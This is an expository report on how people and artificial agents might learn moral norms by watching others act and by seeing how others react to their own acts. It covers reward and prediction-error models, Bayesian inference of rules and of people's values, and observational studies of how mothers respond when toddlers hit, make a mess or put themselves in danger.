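# Learning moral behaviour from observed actions and from others' reactions

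## The two sources: watching others act and seeing how others react to you

Moral learning is the process by which a person or an artificial agent comes to treat some acts as acceptable and others as wrong. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a human tendency to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of the local community from an early age. Some of this learning comes from instruction, when a parent or a law states the rule. Much of it could also come without a stated rule, from watching what others do to each other and what happens next, and from acting and noticing how others respond.

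A single scene can illustrate both sources. One agent hits another, the victim cries out, and a third agent, the learner, watches. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) use this scene in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* to work out what a robot would need to learn moral behaviour, but it applies equally well to a child in a playground.

### What the learner can see from each position

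If the learner connects the cry with the blow, it has evidence that hitting hurts. It also has evidence about the people involved. The hitter may well hit again, and as Balkenius and colleagues point out, the blow could mark the hitter as strong, hostile, dominant or simply bad. What the blow shows about the victim is less clear. Watchers sometimes think less of someone whom others hit, and sometimes think better of the victim to make up for the injury. Watching does the learner no harm, and it can observe far more blows than it would ever give or receive.

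The scene leaves much unclear, though. Nobody has objected yet, and if the hitter walks off with the victim's toy, the learner could reasonably conclude that hitting works. The hitter may have been playing a rough game, or hitting back after an earlier blow that the learner missed. Even if nobody present objects, the hitter may be allowed to do things the learner isn't, as an older brother or a gang leader sometimes is.

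Suppose the learner now hits someone. The victim cries out as before, but this time an onlooker gets angry at the learner. The anger is evidence of more than the harm, because the onlooker objects to the act despite not being hurt by it. The learner also finds out that this onlooker will not let it hit people, even if the older brother gets away with it.

The cry and the anger usually arrive together in this scene, but each can occur without the other. A child may cry at a vaccination, for example, without anyone scolding the nurse. Balkenius and colleagues give the opposite case, a community in which people think it terrible to raise the flag upside down. Onlookers may be furious when someone does this, but no victim cries out, so a learner that attends only to visible suffering will miss the norm. The researchers concede that their own robot could hardly be expected to learn it.

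An onlooker's anger poses a different problem, because several things could have caused it. The learner may have hit too hard, picked a smaller child, or made a noise during a funeral. Or the onlooker may be the victim's sister, who would be angry whatever the group thinks. The learner can't tell which explanation is right from one reaction to one act, and each further trial means hurting someone again. A learner that never hits anyone gets no evidence of this kind about hitting, and one that hits when no onlooker is there hears the victim cry but doesn't see an onlooker get angry.

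*Observational learning* covers everything the learner takes from acts, outcomes and reactions in which it has no part. This includes watching an onlooker scold the original hitter. The two sources differ in whether the act is someone else's or the learner's own, and reactions can be informative in both cases.

### Norms, reactions and sanctions

A *norm* is a standard, shared in a group, that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Kelly and colleagues stress that norms are informal. A law may state a norm, but a norm can shape behaviour without anyone writing it down. Learning from conduct matters so much because many norms have no text to consult.

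What people commonly do is the *descriptive norm*, and what they approve or disapprove of is the *injunctive norm*. If the older children in a playground hit each other daily and every adult who sees it gets angry, hitting is the descriptive norm, but the injunctive norm, at least among the adults, is against it. A learner that watches only acts will form a fair idea of the descriptive norm but may get the injunctive norm backwards. Researchers often define both norms as beliefs. Hot or Cool, a think tank on sustainable living, notes that what counts is the individual's perception of what others do and expect, whether or not it is accurate. A learner can therefore respond sensibly to a norm it has misjudged, for instance because it saw only the few blows that ended in uproar.

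The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a philosophical tradition that makes expectations even more central. This tradition treats a norm as an equilibrium of a game, a pattern that lasts because the members' expectations of one another are self-fulfilling. If that is right, what the learner has to estimate depends partly on everyone else's estimates, and a group's norm can shift without anyone announcing a change.

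In this report, a *moral norm* is a norm about harm, fairness or rights that people treat as binding regardless of what an authority says. A *convention*, such as a dress code, is a norm that people accept could have been different. (Game theorists use "convention" differently, for one kind of pattern sustained by mutual expectations.) The usual test is to ask whether the act would be acceptable if someone in charge lifted the rule. Most people would say that pupils may come without a uniform if the headteacher allows it, but far fewer would say the same of hitting. A learner can't tell from an onlooker's anger alone which kind of norm is involved, because people also get angry about clothes.

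A *reaction* is any visible emotional response to an act. A *sanction* is any response, emotional or not, that rewards compliance with a norm or leaves a violator worse off. A scolding is both. Calmly telling the learner that it may not join the next game is a sanction with no emotional display. When the learner hits someone, the victim's cry is a reaction. It is also a sanction if the learner finds the sound unpleasant, but not if the learner is indifferent to it or enjoys it.

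### What the emotions contribute

The learner reads emotions in others as signals, and its own emotions push it to act. An onlooker's anger, for example, is evidence that somebody disapproves. If the learner itself becomes angry at a hitter, it has a motive to reproach or stop him. Compassion directs its attention to the victim instead and moves it to comfort or protect them. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that a morally competent watcher should feel emotions like these as soon as it sees who was hurt and who did it, and that the feeling should lead it to intervene.

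Guilt, shame and pride concern the learner's own conduct. Guilt is about the act and the harm done, and typically leads people to apologise or repair the harm. Shame is more about how one looks to others, and tends to make people hide. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as an expectation of blame, contempt or ridicule, and pride as an expectation of praise or admiration. On that reading, the learner can feel both before anyone has reacted. People can also feel ashamed of something they did not do, which makes sense if shame is a fear of other people's opinion.

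Under this account of shame, a learner could often feel shame and pride yet care only about how others receive it. Guilt and compassion, as people ordinarily understand them, require some regard for the person affected. An observer who sees a child hang its head after hitting a playmate cannot tell from the posture alone whether the child feels shame, guilt or compassion.

### Four things a learner may acquire

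Suppose that a day later another child grabs the learner's toy, and the learner raises its hand, then lowers it. It has clearly learned something, but at least four different lessons would produce exactly this behaviour.

The learner may have a *habit*. Hitting others ended badly in the past, so its tendency to hit has weakened in similar situations. This type of learning can strengthen or weaken a response without storing what the response led to, which Balkenius and colleagues see as its limitation. Alternatively, the learner may have a *forecast of others' reactions*. It expects a cry and an angry adult, and wants to avoid both. A forecast is more flexible than a habit, because a learner that knows which acts lead to which reactions can also look for an act that brings the reaction it wants.

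The learner may instead hold a *belief about a rule*, that hitting is wrong here or at least against the rules. This belief applies to other people too, so the learner can use it to judge a stranger who hits someone. Finally, the learner may have a *concern for the victim* and not want the other child to get hurt.

The lowered hand looks the same in every case, so telling them apart means changing the circumstances. The table shows what one would expect from a learner that had acquired only one of the four.

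| Acquired | No onlooker, and a victim who cannot cry out | An authority now permits hitting | Someone else hits the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Holds back, if the situation is familiar enough | Holds back at first | No particular response |
| Forecast of reactions | Hits, if it gains by hitting | Hits, if it expects others to accept this | Does whatever it expects others to welcome |
| Belief about a rule | Holds back, if it has a motive to follow rules | Hits if it takes the rule for a convention; holds back if it takes it for a moral norm | Judges the hitter to be in the wrong, and may protest |
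| Concern for the victim | Holds back | Holds back | Comforts or protects the victim |

Real learners will rarely have only one of these motives. A child may at first hold back because it expects others to react badly, repeat the restraint until it becomes a habit, and come to care about its playmates along the way. Believing that a rule exists is also not enough to make someone follow it, since people often knowingly break rules. The learner must also want to comply, perhaps because they expect sanctions or care about the victim.

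The two hardest explanations to tell apart are that the learner expects the victim to cry and that it cares about the victim. A learner that merely finds crying unpleasant will avoid causing it, and may even comfort a crying child to stop the noise. But if it can escape the noise more easily, by leaving the room or covering its ears, it should do that instead. A learner that cares about the victim gains little from leaving, because the victim is still hurt. Restraint after a cry and a single act of comfort are therefore both weak evidence of concern. Help that continues when the learner could easily walk away, or when the victim suffers silently, is stronger evidence.

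### Rules fixed in advance

The obvious alternative to learning from actions and reactions is to give the agent its rules at the start. The best-known proposal for machines is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They then require it to obey orders, and after that to protect itself. A robot under these laws would not need to hit anyone to learn that hitting is wrong, but it would need to recognise a blow and tell it from a playful punch. It would also face a conflict if it saw one person hitting another and could stop the hitter only by hurting him. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, observes that Asimov's stories centre on conflicts of this kind.

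The trouble such a conflict causes depends partly on how strictly the agent must follow its rules. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish hard constraints, which the agent may never violate, from soft ones, which may give way to other goals. A hard rule against using force would keep the learner from pulling the hitter off the victim, while a soft one would allow it but require somebody to decide when the rule may give way. Allen, Wallach and Smit expect fixed constraints to work only in situations the designers predicted. They also doubt that training would be reliable, given how often it fails with people.

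*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) called these options top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the names that much of the later literature uses. The fullest definitions are in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010). In a *top-down* design, the designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules in advance, work out the computation it requires, and build the system to carry it out. A *bottom-up* design may use a theory to specify what the system should achieve, but how the system makes decisions comes from learning, development or simulated evolution rather than from the theory. A *hybrid* design keeps the flexibility of learned responses and checks the resulting choices against explicit principles, so its designers must also specify how the two parts interact.

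Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe a continuum from top-down to bottom-up methods, with most existing techniques near one end or the other. They place logical rules that bind a system at the top-down end. At the bottom-up end, they place inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would explain observed behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output. These two techniques correspond fairly closely to the learner's two positions in the hitting scene, since the first uses what others do and the second uses how others respond to the agent's own acts. Agents that learn by trial and error but receive an internal reward based on a stated moral principle fall between the two ends.

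Humans seem to be hybrids too. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen describes moral agency as a mixture of bottom-up and top-down processes that often run on different time scales. People can ask only a few questions before they act, so they reflect afterwards, hoping to respond better next time. For example, a child who hits back instantly and broods about it that evening is using both kinds of process.

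The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" describe where an agent's norms come from, not which of the four acquisitions it ends up with. A bottom-up learner may come to believe explicitly that hitting is wrong, much as if someone had written the rule in, or it may only learn to predict accurately who gets angry and when. A top-down agent can follow its rule against hitting perfectly without any concern for the person it might have hit.

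## Formal models of learning from acts and reactions

A formal model of moral learning has to specify what the learner remembers, what it treats as evidence, and how new evidence changes what it remembers. Researchers have built three main kinds. In the first, other people's reactions serve as rewards and penalties that raise or lower the value the learner puts on an act. In the second, the learner starts with a set of possible rules and infers which best explains the violations it has seen. In the third, the learner infers from people's choices how much they care about themselves and others.

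A learner can acquire habits and forecasts of reactions from rewards, and beliefs about rules from inference over rules. It can also learn what other people care about by inferring their values, but coming to care about the same things takes a further step.

### Reactions as reward

The simplest model stores one number for each act, the value the learner expects from it. Call this number Q, and let r be the value of what actually happened. The difference, r − Q, is the *prediction error*. It is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse. The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened:

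new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the learner relies only on its latest experience, and near 0 its estimates barely change. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) describes the prediction error as the signal that drives learning from one's own outcomes, and reviews evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry it.

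Suppose, using invented numbers, that hitting gets a child a toy worth 2. Nobody has objected so far, so Q = 2. This time an onlooker scolds the child. The scolding is worth −5, so the total value of the hit is −3. The prediction error is −3 − 2 = −5. With α = 0.2, Q falls by 1, from 2 to 1, and the child still expects to gain by hitting. A second identical scolding brings Q down to 0.2, and a third to about −0.4. If doing nothing is worth 0, the child prefers it to hitting only after the third scolding.

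Occasional scolding may never make Q negative. If onlookers object to a fraction p of the hits, Q settles around 2 − 5p, which is negative only if p is above 0.4, so a child scolded for three hits in ten will go on hitting. Most versions of the model also keep a separate value for each situation. In these versions, Q ends up near −3 when an onlooker is present and near 2 when nobody is, so the child learns to hit only when nobody is watching.

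The model needs some source for r, since a frown means nothing to a robot unless its designers arrange for it to matter. Balkenius and colleagues derive the value from emotions, using a four-part space that they adapt from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing fails to come, and relief when the bad thing does. Each of the four has its own strength, because a learner can expect good and bad from the same event, such as a toy and a scolding. The overall value, or valence, counts hope and relief as positive and the other two as negative:

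V = hope − fear − frustration + relief

A second weighted sum of the same four numbers gives arousal, which could determine how much attention the robot pays to an event.

Shame and pride are the social counterparts of fear and hope in this scheme. If the expected reaction does not come, the learner should feel something like relief or frustration, although the social versions have no special names. Reactions can also exceed what the learner expected, as when undeserved praise leads to embarrassment or excessive punishment to humiliation.

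After an event, the valence of the learner's new emotional state equals the valence of what happened minus the valence of what the learner expected. Suppose a child hits someone and expects a scolding with a valence of −5, but nobody says anything. The valence of the child's new state is 0 − (−5) = +5, a strong relief. If another child shares a toy, expects praise with a valence of +2, and also meets silence, the result is 0 − 2 = −2. An onlooker's silence is therefore not necessarily neutral, since it can reward hitting and penalise sharing. The equation fixes only the overall valence, so individuals can reach the same value through different mixtures of emotion.

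Balkenius and colleagues link feelings to behaviour by noting that valence can serve as the value in ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot stores an expected value for each combination of situation and act, and usually picks the act with the highest expected value.

They then apply the same update to acts that the robot only watches. If seeing a blow activates the motor codes the robot would use to hit someone, the victim's reaction can lower the value of hitting exactly as if the robot had struck the blow. In the illustration, a spectator's Q also drops from 2 to 1 when it registers the victim's cry as −3.

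However, a watched scene has outcomes for more than one person. The hitter now has the toy and may look pleased. If the spectator sets r to 2, the value of the hitter's smile, the prediction error is zero and the spectator values the blow as before. Balkenius and colleagues use the victim's reaction as the signal, and much of their model's moral content comes from that choice.

Joiner and colleagues doubt that a learner can learn about another agent with such a simple method, and think it needs a model of the other agent's thoughts and likely actions. The two groups are partly discussing different tasks. A learner only needs to dislike a victim's cry to assign a lower value to hitting afterwards, but it needs some representation of that particular victim to predict whether they will cry next time.

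The neural evidence that Joiner and colleagues review also suggests that animals don't treat others' outcomes quite like their own. Rats released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when they saw another rat get a reward than when the reward went to an empty box. They released considerably more for a reward of their own. In monkeys, neurons in the striatum responded to the animal's own rewards and to others' actions, but not to others' rewards. These experiments used rewards rather than blows and scoldings, but if the pattern carries over, the same cry should change Q less for a spectator than for the one who struck the blow.

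### Model-free and model-based learning

Habits and forecasts of reactions correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores only Q and forms habits. A *model-based* learner stores the consequences of each act and works out the act's value when it has to choose. In the simplest version Balkenius and colleagues describe, the learner keeps a list of acts paired with outcomes, from its own experience or from watching others.

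Model-based and model-free learners behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose each has been scolded for hitting so often that it values hitting at −3, and then the only adult who ever objected leaves for good. The model-based learner expects two outcomes from hitting, a toy worth 2 and a scolding worth −5. It removes the scolding and immediately values hitting at 2. The model-free learner still values hitting at −3. Because it no longer hits anyone, it can't correct this value from its own experience, though it could do so by watching others hit without being scolded.

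In this example, the simpler learner is less likely to hurt a playmate. That changes if the model-based learner also counts the victim's pain as an outcome and gives it a large enough negative value of its own. It then holds back after the adult has gone, and it can also predict that an act it has never tried would hurt.

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used this contrast to explain moral judgement. Balkenius and colleagues summarise the idea as follows. Some responses to moral dilemmas may depend heavily on an immediate emotional reaction, which would mean they rely on model-free values or automatic responses to a stimulus. Others may come from thinking more deeply about where each option leads. Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several might be responding to a low stored value for harming people, while someone who accepts may have compared the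 outcomes. This is a hypothesis about which process dominates, and a person could also reach either answer in another way, such as by applying a rule.

### Inferring the rule

A learner that assigns a low value to hitting still doesn't know whether biting is also forbidden. It needs some idea of the rule's scope, which explicit instruction seldom provides. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules, and mostly said "no!" or "don't!" when they did. A child therefore has to infer the scope from a few examples, usually without hearing which acts or people the rule doesn't cover.

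Bayes' theorem describes how a rational learner would use observations to compare two candidate rules. The learner starts with *prior odds* between the rules and multiplies them by the probability of the observations if the first rule were true, divided by their probability if the second were true.

Suppose there are 12 kinds of act on a playground. Four hurt someone (hitting, kicking, biting and pushing) and eight don't (such as running, shouting and climbing). Rule A forbids only the four, and rule B forbids all 12. A newcomer hears a teacher point out a hit, a bite and a push as violations. If each example is a random draw from the acts that the true rule forbids, each had a probability of 1/4 under A and 1/12 under B. The probability of all three is then 1/64 under A and 1/1,728 under B, a ratio of 27 to 1. If the newcomer initially thought the two rules equally likely, it should now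 be about 96% confident in A, because 27/28 ≈ 0.96.

Rule B also fits everything the newcomer has heard, but if it were true, it would be quite a coincidence that all three examples involved somebody getting hurt. Psychologists call the underlying idea the *size principle*. When two rules fit the examples and one's scope lies inside the other's, each further example favours the narrower rule, and the advantage grows exponentially. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, takes the principle from research on word learning and offers it as an explanation of subtle moral distinctions, which other theorists attribute to emotion or to an innate moral grammar.

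Prior expectations can replace several examples. A newcomer that starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the narrow rule reaches 27 to 1 after a single violation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that a similar prior expectation explains why people, after one example, took a rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people expect this because most rules they have encountered are of that type, though the expectation may instead be innate.

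The same arithmetic applies to whom a rule covers. In Partington and colleagues' set-up, two invented groups share an island, and the learner sees four violations, all by members of one group. If that group makes up 20% of the population, each violation favours a rule for that group alone over a rule for both groups by 5 to 1. Four violations, treated as independent draws, favour it by 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80%, the same calculation gives only about 2.4 to 1. A learner with no tribal bias could therefore come to believe that a norm binds only one group, just from the examples it happened to see. Real participants' choices shifted in the predicted direction, though they chose the rule for both groups more often than a Bayesian learner with no prior preference would.

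### Acts that nobody punishes

The ratio of 27 to 1 depends on how the learner got the examples. Suppose the newcomer itself hits, bites and pushes, and is scolded each time. These examples come from the newcomer's own repertoire, not from the range of forbidden acts, and rules A and B both imply a scolding for all three. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the newcomer learns nothing about whether running is also forbidden. Someone who hears a representative set of corrections can thus learn more about a rule's scope from three scoldings than the one being scolded. But a spectator may not hear a representative set either, if the other children only ever hit and push.

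A newcomer can also learn from acts that get no reaction. Suppose rule A allows running across the playground and rule B forbids it, and onlookers object to half of all forbidden acts and never to an allowed one. The newcomer runs across and nobody objects. Silence was certain under rule A and had a probability of 1/2 under rule B, so it favours A by 2 to 1. Three such silences favour A by 8 to 1. If onlookers object to only one forbidden act in ten, three silences favour A by less than 1.4 to 1. If they always object, one silence rules B out.

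An unpunished blow doesn't help a learner choose between the two rules, because both forbid hitting. It suggests that enforcement is lax or that neither rule is in force.

The learner will have no evidence about many acts, because nobody has done or mentioned them. It could assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call *natural liberty*, or that whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden, which is *residual prohibition*. Experiments by Gaus and Nichols in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* suggest that people tend to assume natural liberty after learning prohibitions and residual prohibition after learning permissions. The book chapter *Closure* explains the assumption of natural liberty by how teachers choose examples. If a teacher conveys a system by listing what it forbids, leaving an act off the list is a sign that the act is allowed.

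People also seem to assume that acts not covered by any rule are allowed when the evidence is mixed. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume this, although less so for acts that might cause harm. Young children may be stricter than adults after hearing prohibitions, according to *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026).

A child who learns only from scoldings has, in effect, a list of prohibited acts. Adults scold when they happen to be present and annoyed, so an act's absence from this list is much weaker evidence that the act is allowed than its absence from a list a teacher compiled to instruct the child.

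### When several rules fit

In the illustration, rule A lies inside rule B, but candidate rules often differ in kind as well as in scope. Partington and colleagues give the example of a learner who is shown several violations, each involving a member of a group called the Hibbles wearing a hat. The rule could be about hats, about Hibbles, or about Hibbles in hats. Similarly, the newcomer in the playground could have discovered a rule against hurting people, against hurting smaller children, or against doing either where the teacher can see.

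The size principle isn't enough on its own, because it would favour the narrowest rule that covers the examples, such as one against hitting Tom on a Tuesday. The learner avoids such rules because it either never considers them or gives them a very low prior. So the model explains how a learner chooses between reasonable candidates, but most of the judgement about what is reasonable comes from the modeller, or from whatever the learner started with.

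### Inferring what people value

Inverse reinforcement learning rests on the idea that people's choices can also show what they care about. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* to estimate how much two cultural groups valued helping another player in a cooking game. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) connects norm learning with a wider family of models that infer beliefs, desires and emotions from what people do. Balkenius and colleagues' robot makes a simple inference of this kind when it watches someone move near an object and tests whether the path looks like approach, avoidance or indifference.

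The inference needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. A common one is that the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(act) ∝ exp(β × value of the act)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other equal exp(β × difference in value). The randomness accounts for people's mistakes and their uncertainty about what an option is worth.

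Suppose a boy shares his toy one time in four when he has the chance. The odds of sharing are 1 to 3, so if β = 1, sharing is worth ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1 relative to keeping the toy. If β = 5, the same behaviour implies a difference of only about −0.2. An observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the boy is mildly reluctant and consistent, or more reluctant and erratic.

The gap also doesn't show why he shares. Suppose giving up the toy contributes −2 to the total. Since the total is −1.1, something else must contribute about 0.9 in favour of sharing. He may enjoy the other child's pleasure, or he may fear blame for being selfish. Both explanations predict that he shares 25% of the time in front of onlookers, so observing more of his public choices would not distinguish them.

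Private choices might show whether he cares about the other child or only fears blame. He should still share 25% of the time in private if he cares, but only about 12% of the time if he fears blame, because the gap then widens to −2. A single choice is weak evidence, since a private gift is only about twice as likely if he is kind, and a private refusal is about 1.2 times as likely if he fears blame. The learner would need to see quite a few private choices, and these are hard to observe. A boy who shares out of habit would also look kind on this test.

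### How much people weigh each other's welfare

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, apply this kind of inference to the trade-offs people make between their own interests and those of others. They assume that a person i values an outcome as follows:

value to i = (1 − γ) × i's own welfare + γ × the sum, over every other person j, of a(i,j) × j's welfare

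Here γ is the overall weight that i gives to other people. If γ is 0, i is entirely selfish. a(i,j) is how much i cares about j in particular. It is the sum of the weights of the general principles that apply to their relationship: that j is family, belongs to i's group, has a record of mutual help with i, is part of a wider circle of cooperators, or is simply a person. Personal attachment can raise or lower the total.

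Suppose a girl gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.4 to kin and 0.1 to people in general, so that γ = 0.5. A gift costs her 2 and benefits the recipient by 6. Giving to her sister is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1) × 6 = 0.5. Giving to a stranger is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 = −0.7. With β = 1, she gives to her sister about 62% of the time and to the stranger about 33%. An observer who knows the costs and benefits can infer the weights from how often she gives, and then predict how she would treat a brother the observer has never seen her meet.

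Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that individuals' weights vary around their group's average, and that the learner estimates the weights and the average together. In this model, the average is the group's norm, and the learner uses it as a first guess about any member it has just met.

In their simulations, a learner watched a society of 20 agents in two groups. Every decision it saw was different. Some agents gave up their own welfare for someone else, and others chose which of two people would benefit. The learner saw mostly its own kin and group and quickly worked out their weights, but it remained very unsure about the other group. It was also slow to detect personal ties of mutual help, which were rare.

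Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not model fear of blame as a separate motive. Their agents do not plan for the repercussions of their acts, and any benefit to reputation counts towards the weights for mutual help. If real people share partly to avoid criticism, a learner that uses this model will conclude that they care about each other more than they do. The model also allows two explanations when someone is kind to a few members of another group. The person could have little bias against the group, or could be strongly biased but have a few friends in it.

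### From knowing others' values to changing one's own

A learner can estimate everyone's weights perfectly and still be selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add two ways for the learner's own weights to change. In *external alignment*, the learner moves its weights towards those of people it cares about, giving more influence to those it cares about more. For example, suppose there is only one principle, and a child's mother gives strangers a weight of 0.8 while a friend gives them 0.2. If the child cares three times as much about its mother as about the friend, the best compromise is the weighted average, 0.65.

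This gives reactions a different role than they have in a reward model. A scolding is partly evidence of the scolder's values, which the learner may adopt if it loves the scolder but can note without adopting if the scolder is a stranger. In the basic reward model, two equally unpleasant scoldings have the same effect, whoever gives them.

*Internal alignment* can produce new values, whereas external alignment can only spread and blend values that somebody already has. When a learner finds that it cares about a particular person more than its principles imply, it changes the principles to reduce the mismatch. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. They acknowledge that the learner could instead treat the friend as an exception or let the friendship cool. Hatred works in the opposite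 direction, and a learner may give less weight to a whole group after a bad experience with one person.

They simulated how this would affect values over generations in a society that began with narrow loyalties. When 5% of each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person, values barely changed. At 25%, broad concern for others became dominant within three generations. When agents formed attachments mainly to those they met most, usually members of their own group, the same shift took around ten generations at 25%. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed. These results follow from the model's assumptions and aren't evidence that societies change in this way.

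### How the models compare

| Model | What the learner stores | How a norm changes | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, model-free | A value for each act, or for each act in each situation | Gradually, through new prediction errors | Blames whichever act came just before the reaction; stops learning about acts it avoids |
| Reward, model-based | Acts paired with their outcomes, and a value for each outcome | At once, if it learns that an outcome has changed | Exploits gaps in enforcement if it does not care about the victim |
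| Rule inference | Candidate rules and the probability of each | Through examples that one rule explains better than another | Cannot find a rule it never considered; misjudges scope if the examples are unrepresentative |
| Value inference | Estimated weights that people give to one another's welfare | Through new evidence about others' weights, or through changes in whom the learner cares about | Mistakes fear of blame for concern, or friendship for impartiality |

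Misattributing a reaction distorts learning most in the model-free case. If the child hits someone during a funeral and the onlooker is angry about the noise, the Q-value for hitting still falls. For this reason, Balkenius and colleagues consider it essential to perceive cause and responsibility, and want their robot to infer who did what to whom from the movements it sees. That would help the robot identify the hitter, but not tell whether the onlooker objected to the blow or the noise.

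A rule-inferring learner can allow for such errors if it expects some. In the strict version of the playground example, one scolding for running would eliminate rule A, however strong the earlier evidence was. Suppose the learner instead assumes that one scolding in ten is misdirected and falls on one of the 12 acts at random. The three original examples then favour A by about 22 to 1 instead of 27 to 1, and the scolding for running cuts this to 2.2 to 1. The learner is still about 69% confident in A and can wait for more evidence.

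Biased samples affect all the models. A spectator that notices only the blows that end in uproar will value hitting at −3, even if seven hitters in ten get away with it and the true average is 0.5. This bias makes the learner better behaved, but the learner could just as easily see only the blows that worked and value hitting too highly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner rarely saw the other group and stayed uncertain about it, but a model that stores a single number for each act cannot record that it has seen too little.

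When several rules or motives fit the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind don't help. The learner needs a case for which they make different predictions, such as a private chance to share or a Glerk in a hat. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues raise the possibility that a child or a machine could ask about ambiguous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Asking would also let the learner clarify a rule about hitting without anyone being hurt.

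## Observation in families: how adults react when young children do wrong

How much a child can learn from scoldings depends on how often adults object, which acts they object to, and whether they react differently to biting than to spilling milk. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, recorded mothers' reactions in 26 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. An observer filmed each family for two and a half hours when the youngest child was about 14 months old, and filmed most families again at 19 and 24 months. Every family had an older child under eight, and every visit included a meal. The observer logged each time the mother tried to stop the younger child or criticised its behaviour, and phoned her afterwards if her reason was unclear.

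Mothers stepped in 1,861 times, or about ten times an hour. In 56% of cases the child was making a mess or causing some other inconvenience, and in 38% the child was in danger, for example from climbing on the furniture. Only 120 cases, about 6%, involved harm to a parent, a sibling or a pet, or about one every hour and a half. A toddler who treated every "no" alike would mostly learn to avoid mess and danger.

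Dahl (2014) counted 172 occasions on which a child hit, bit, kicked or otherwise used force on someone in *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions*, a dissertation on the same families. The mother intervened in 94 of them, so the child met no objection from her almost half the time. This doesn't measure how much mothers tolerate, because some of the other acts were accidents or happened while she was in another room. In another 26 cases, the mother stopped the child before it had hurt anyone, so the child faced a reaction without hearing a victim cry.

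About half of the 172 acts were deliberate and unprovoked, and the children never looked upset during these. Dahl suggests they may have been playing or exploring what happens when they use force on someone. If so, they were learning from reactions to their own acts. Unprovoked force rose from 0.85 acts per visit at 14 months to 1.42 at 19 months, then fell slightly to 1.27 at 24 months. The fall could mean the children were beginning to learn the norm. But provoked force kept rising over the same period, so any such learning had not yet stopped them from hitting back.

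### Commands, force and tone of voice

Mothers reacted differently to the three kinds of transgression, though the differences were often modest. The table gives the main results from Dahl's recordings.

| | Child harmed someone | Child endangered itself | Child caused inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions in which the mother used physical force, such as holding the child back | 18% | 15% | 11% |
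| Commands that were direct ("don't hit") and not a question or suggestion | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Cases in which she tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Cases in which she comforted or otherwise softened the intervention, if the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Cases in which she compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Cases in which the child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

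Most mothers were more likely to give direct commands after harm than after other transgressions, but only 43% were more likely to use physical force. The figure of 8% for softening is uncertain because it rests on about 13 cases, as few children became upset when their mothers stopped them from hurting someone.

Mothers were firmer about harm to others even though the possible injuries were less severe. Coders rated how badly someone could have been hurt in each case, from 1 for harm that takes repeated exposure to 5 for being hit by a car. Dangers to the child averaged 2.9 and harm to others 2.1. Dahl offers other reasons for the mothers' firmness. Parents can put a gate across the stairs, but a child can bite whenever someone is within reach. A child who falls off the sofa also gets hurt, which discourages climbing up again, whereas biting a sister has no bad consequence for the biter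 unless somebody reacts. In the reward model's terms, nearly all of the penalty for biting has to come from other people.

Mothers' voices varied too. Dahl and three colleagues studied this in 2014, using recordings from homes and a task in which mothers watched clips of infants misbehaving and responded with the fixed phrase "No, don't do that," so only their tone could vary. As Dahl summarises the results, mothers were most likely to sound stern and intensely angry about harm to others, and fearful about danger to the child. They more often sounded loving or playful about a mess. Mild anger was equally common in all three situations, so a child could learn little from a mildly cross "no" about what kind of rule it had broken.

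Mothers in that study responded to 85% of harmful acts, 62% of dangerous ones and 46% of inconvenient ones. These rates probably come from the clips, where the mother sees everything. That would explain why the rate for harmful acts is so much higher than the 55% of acts of force that brought an intervention at home.

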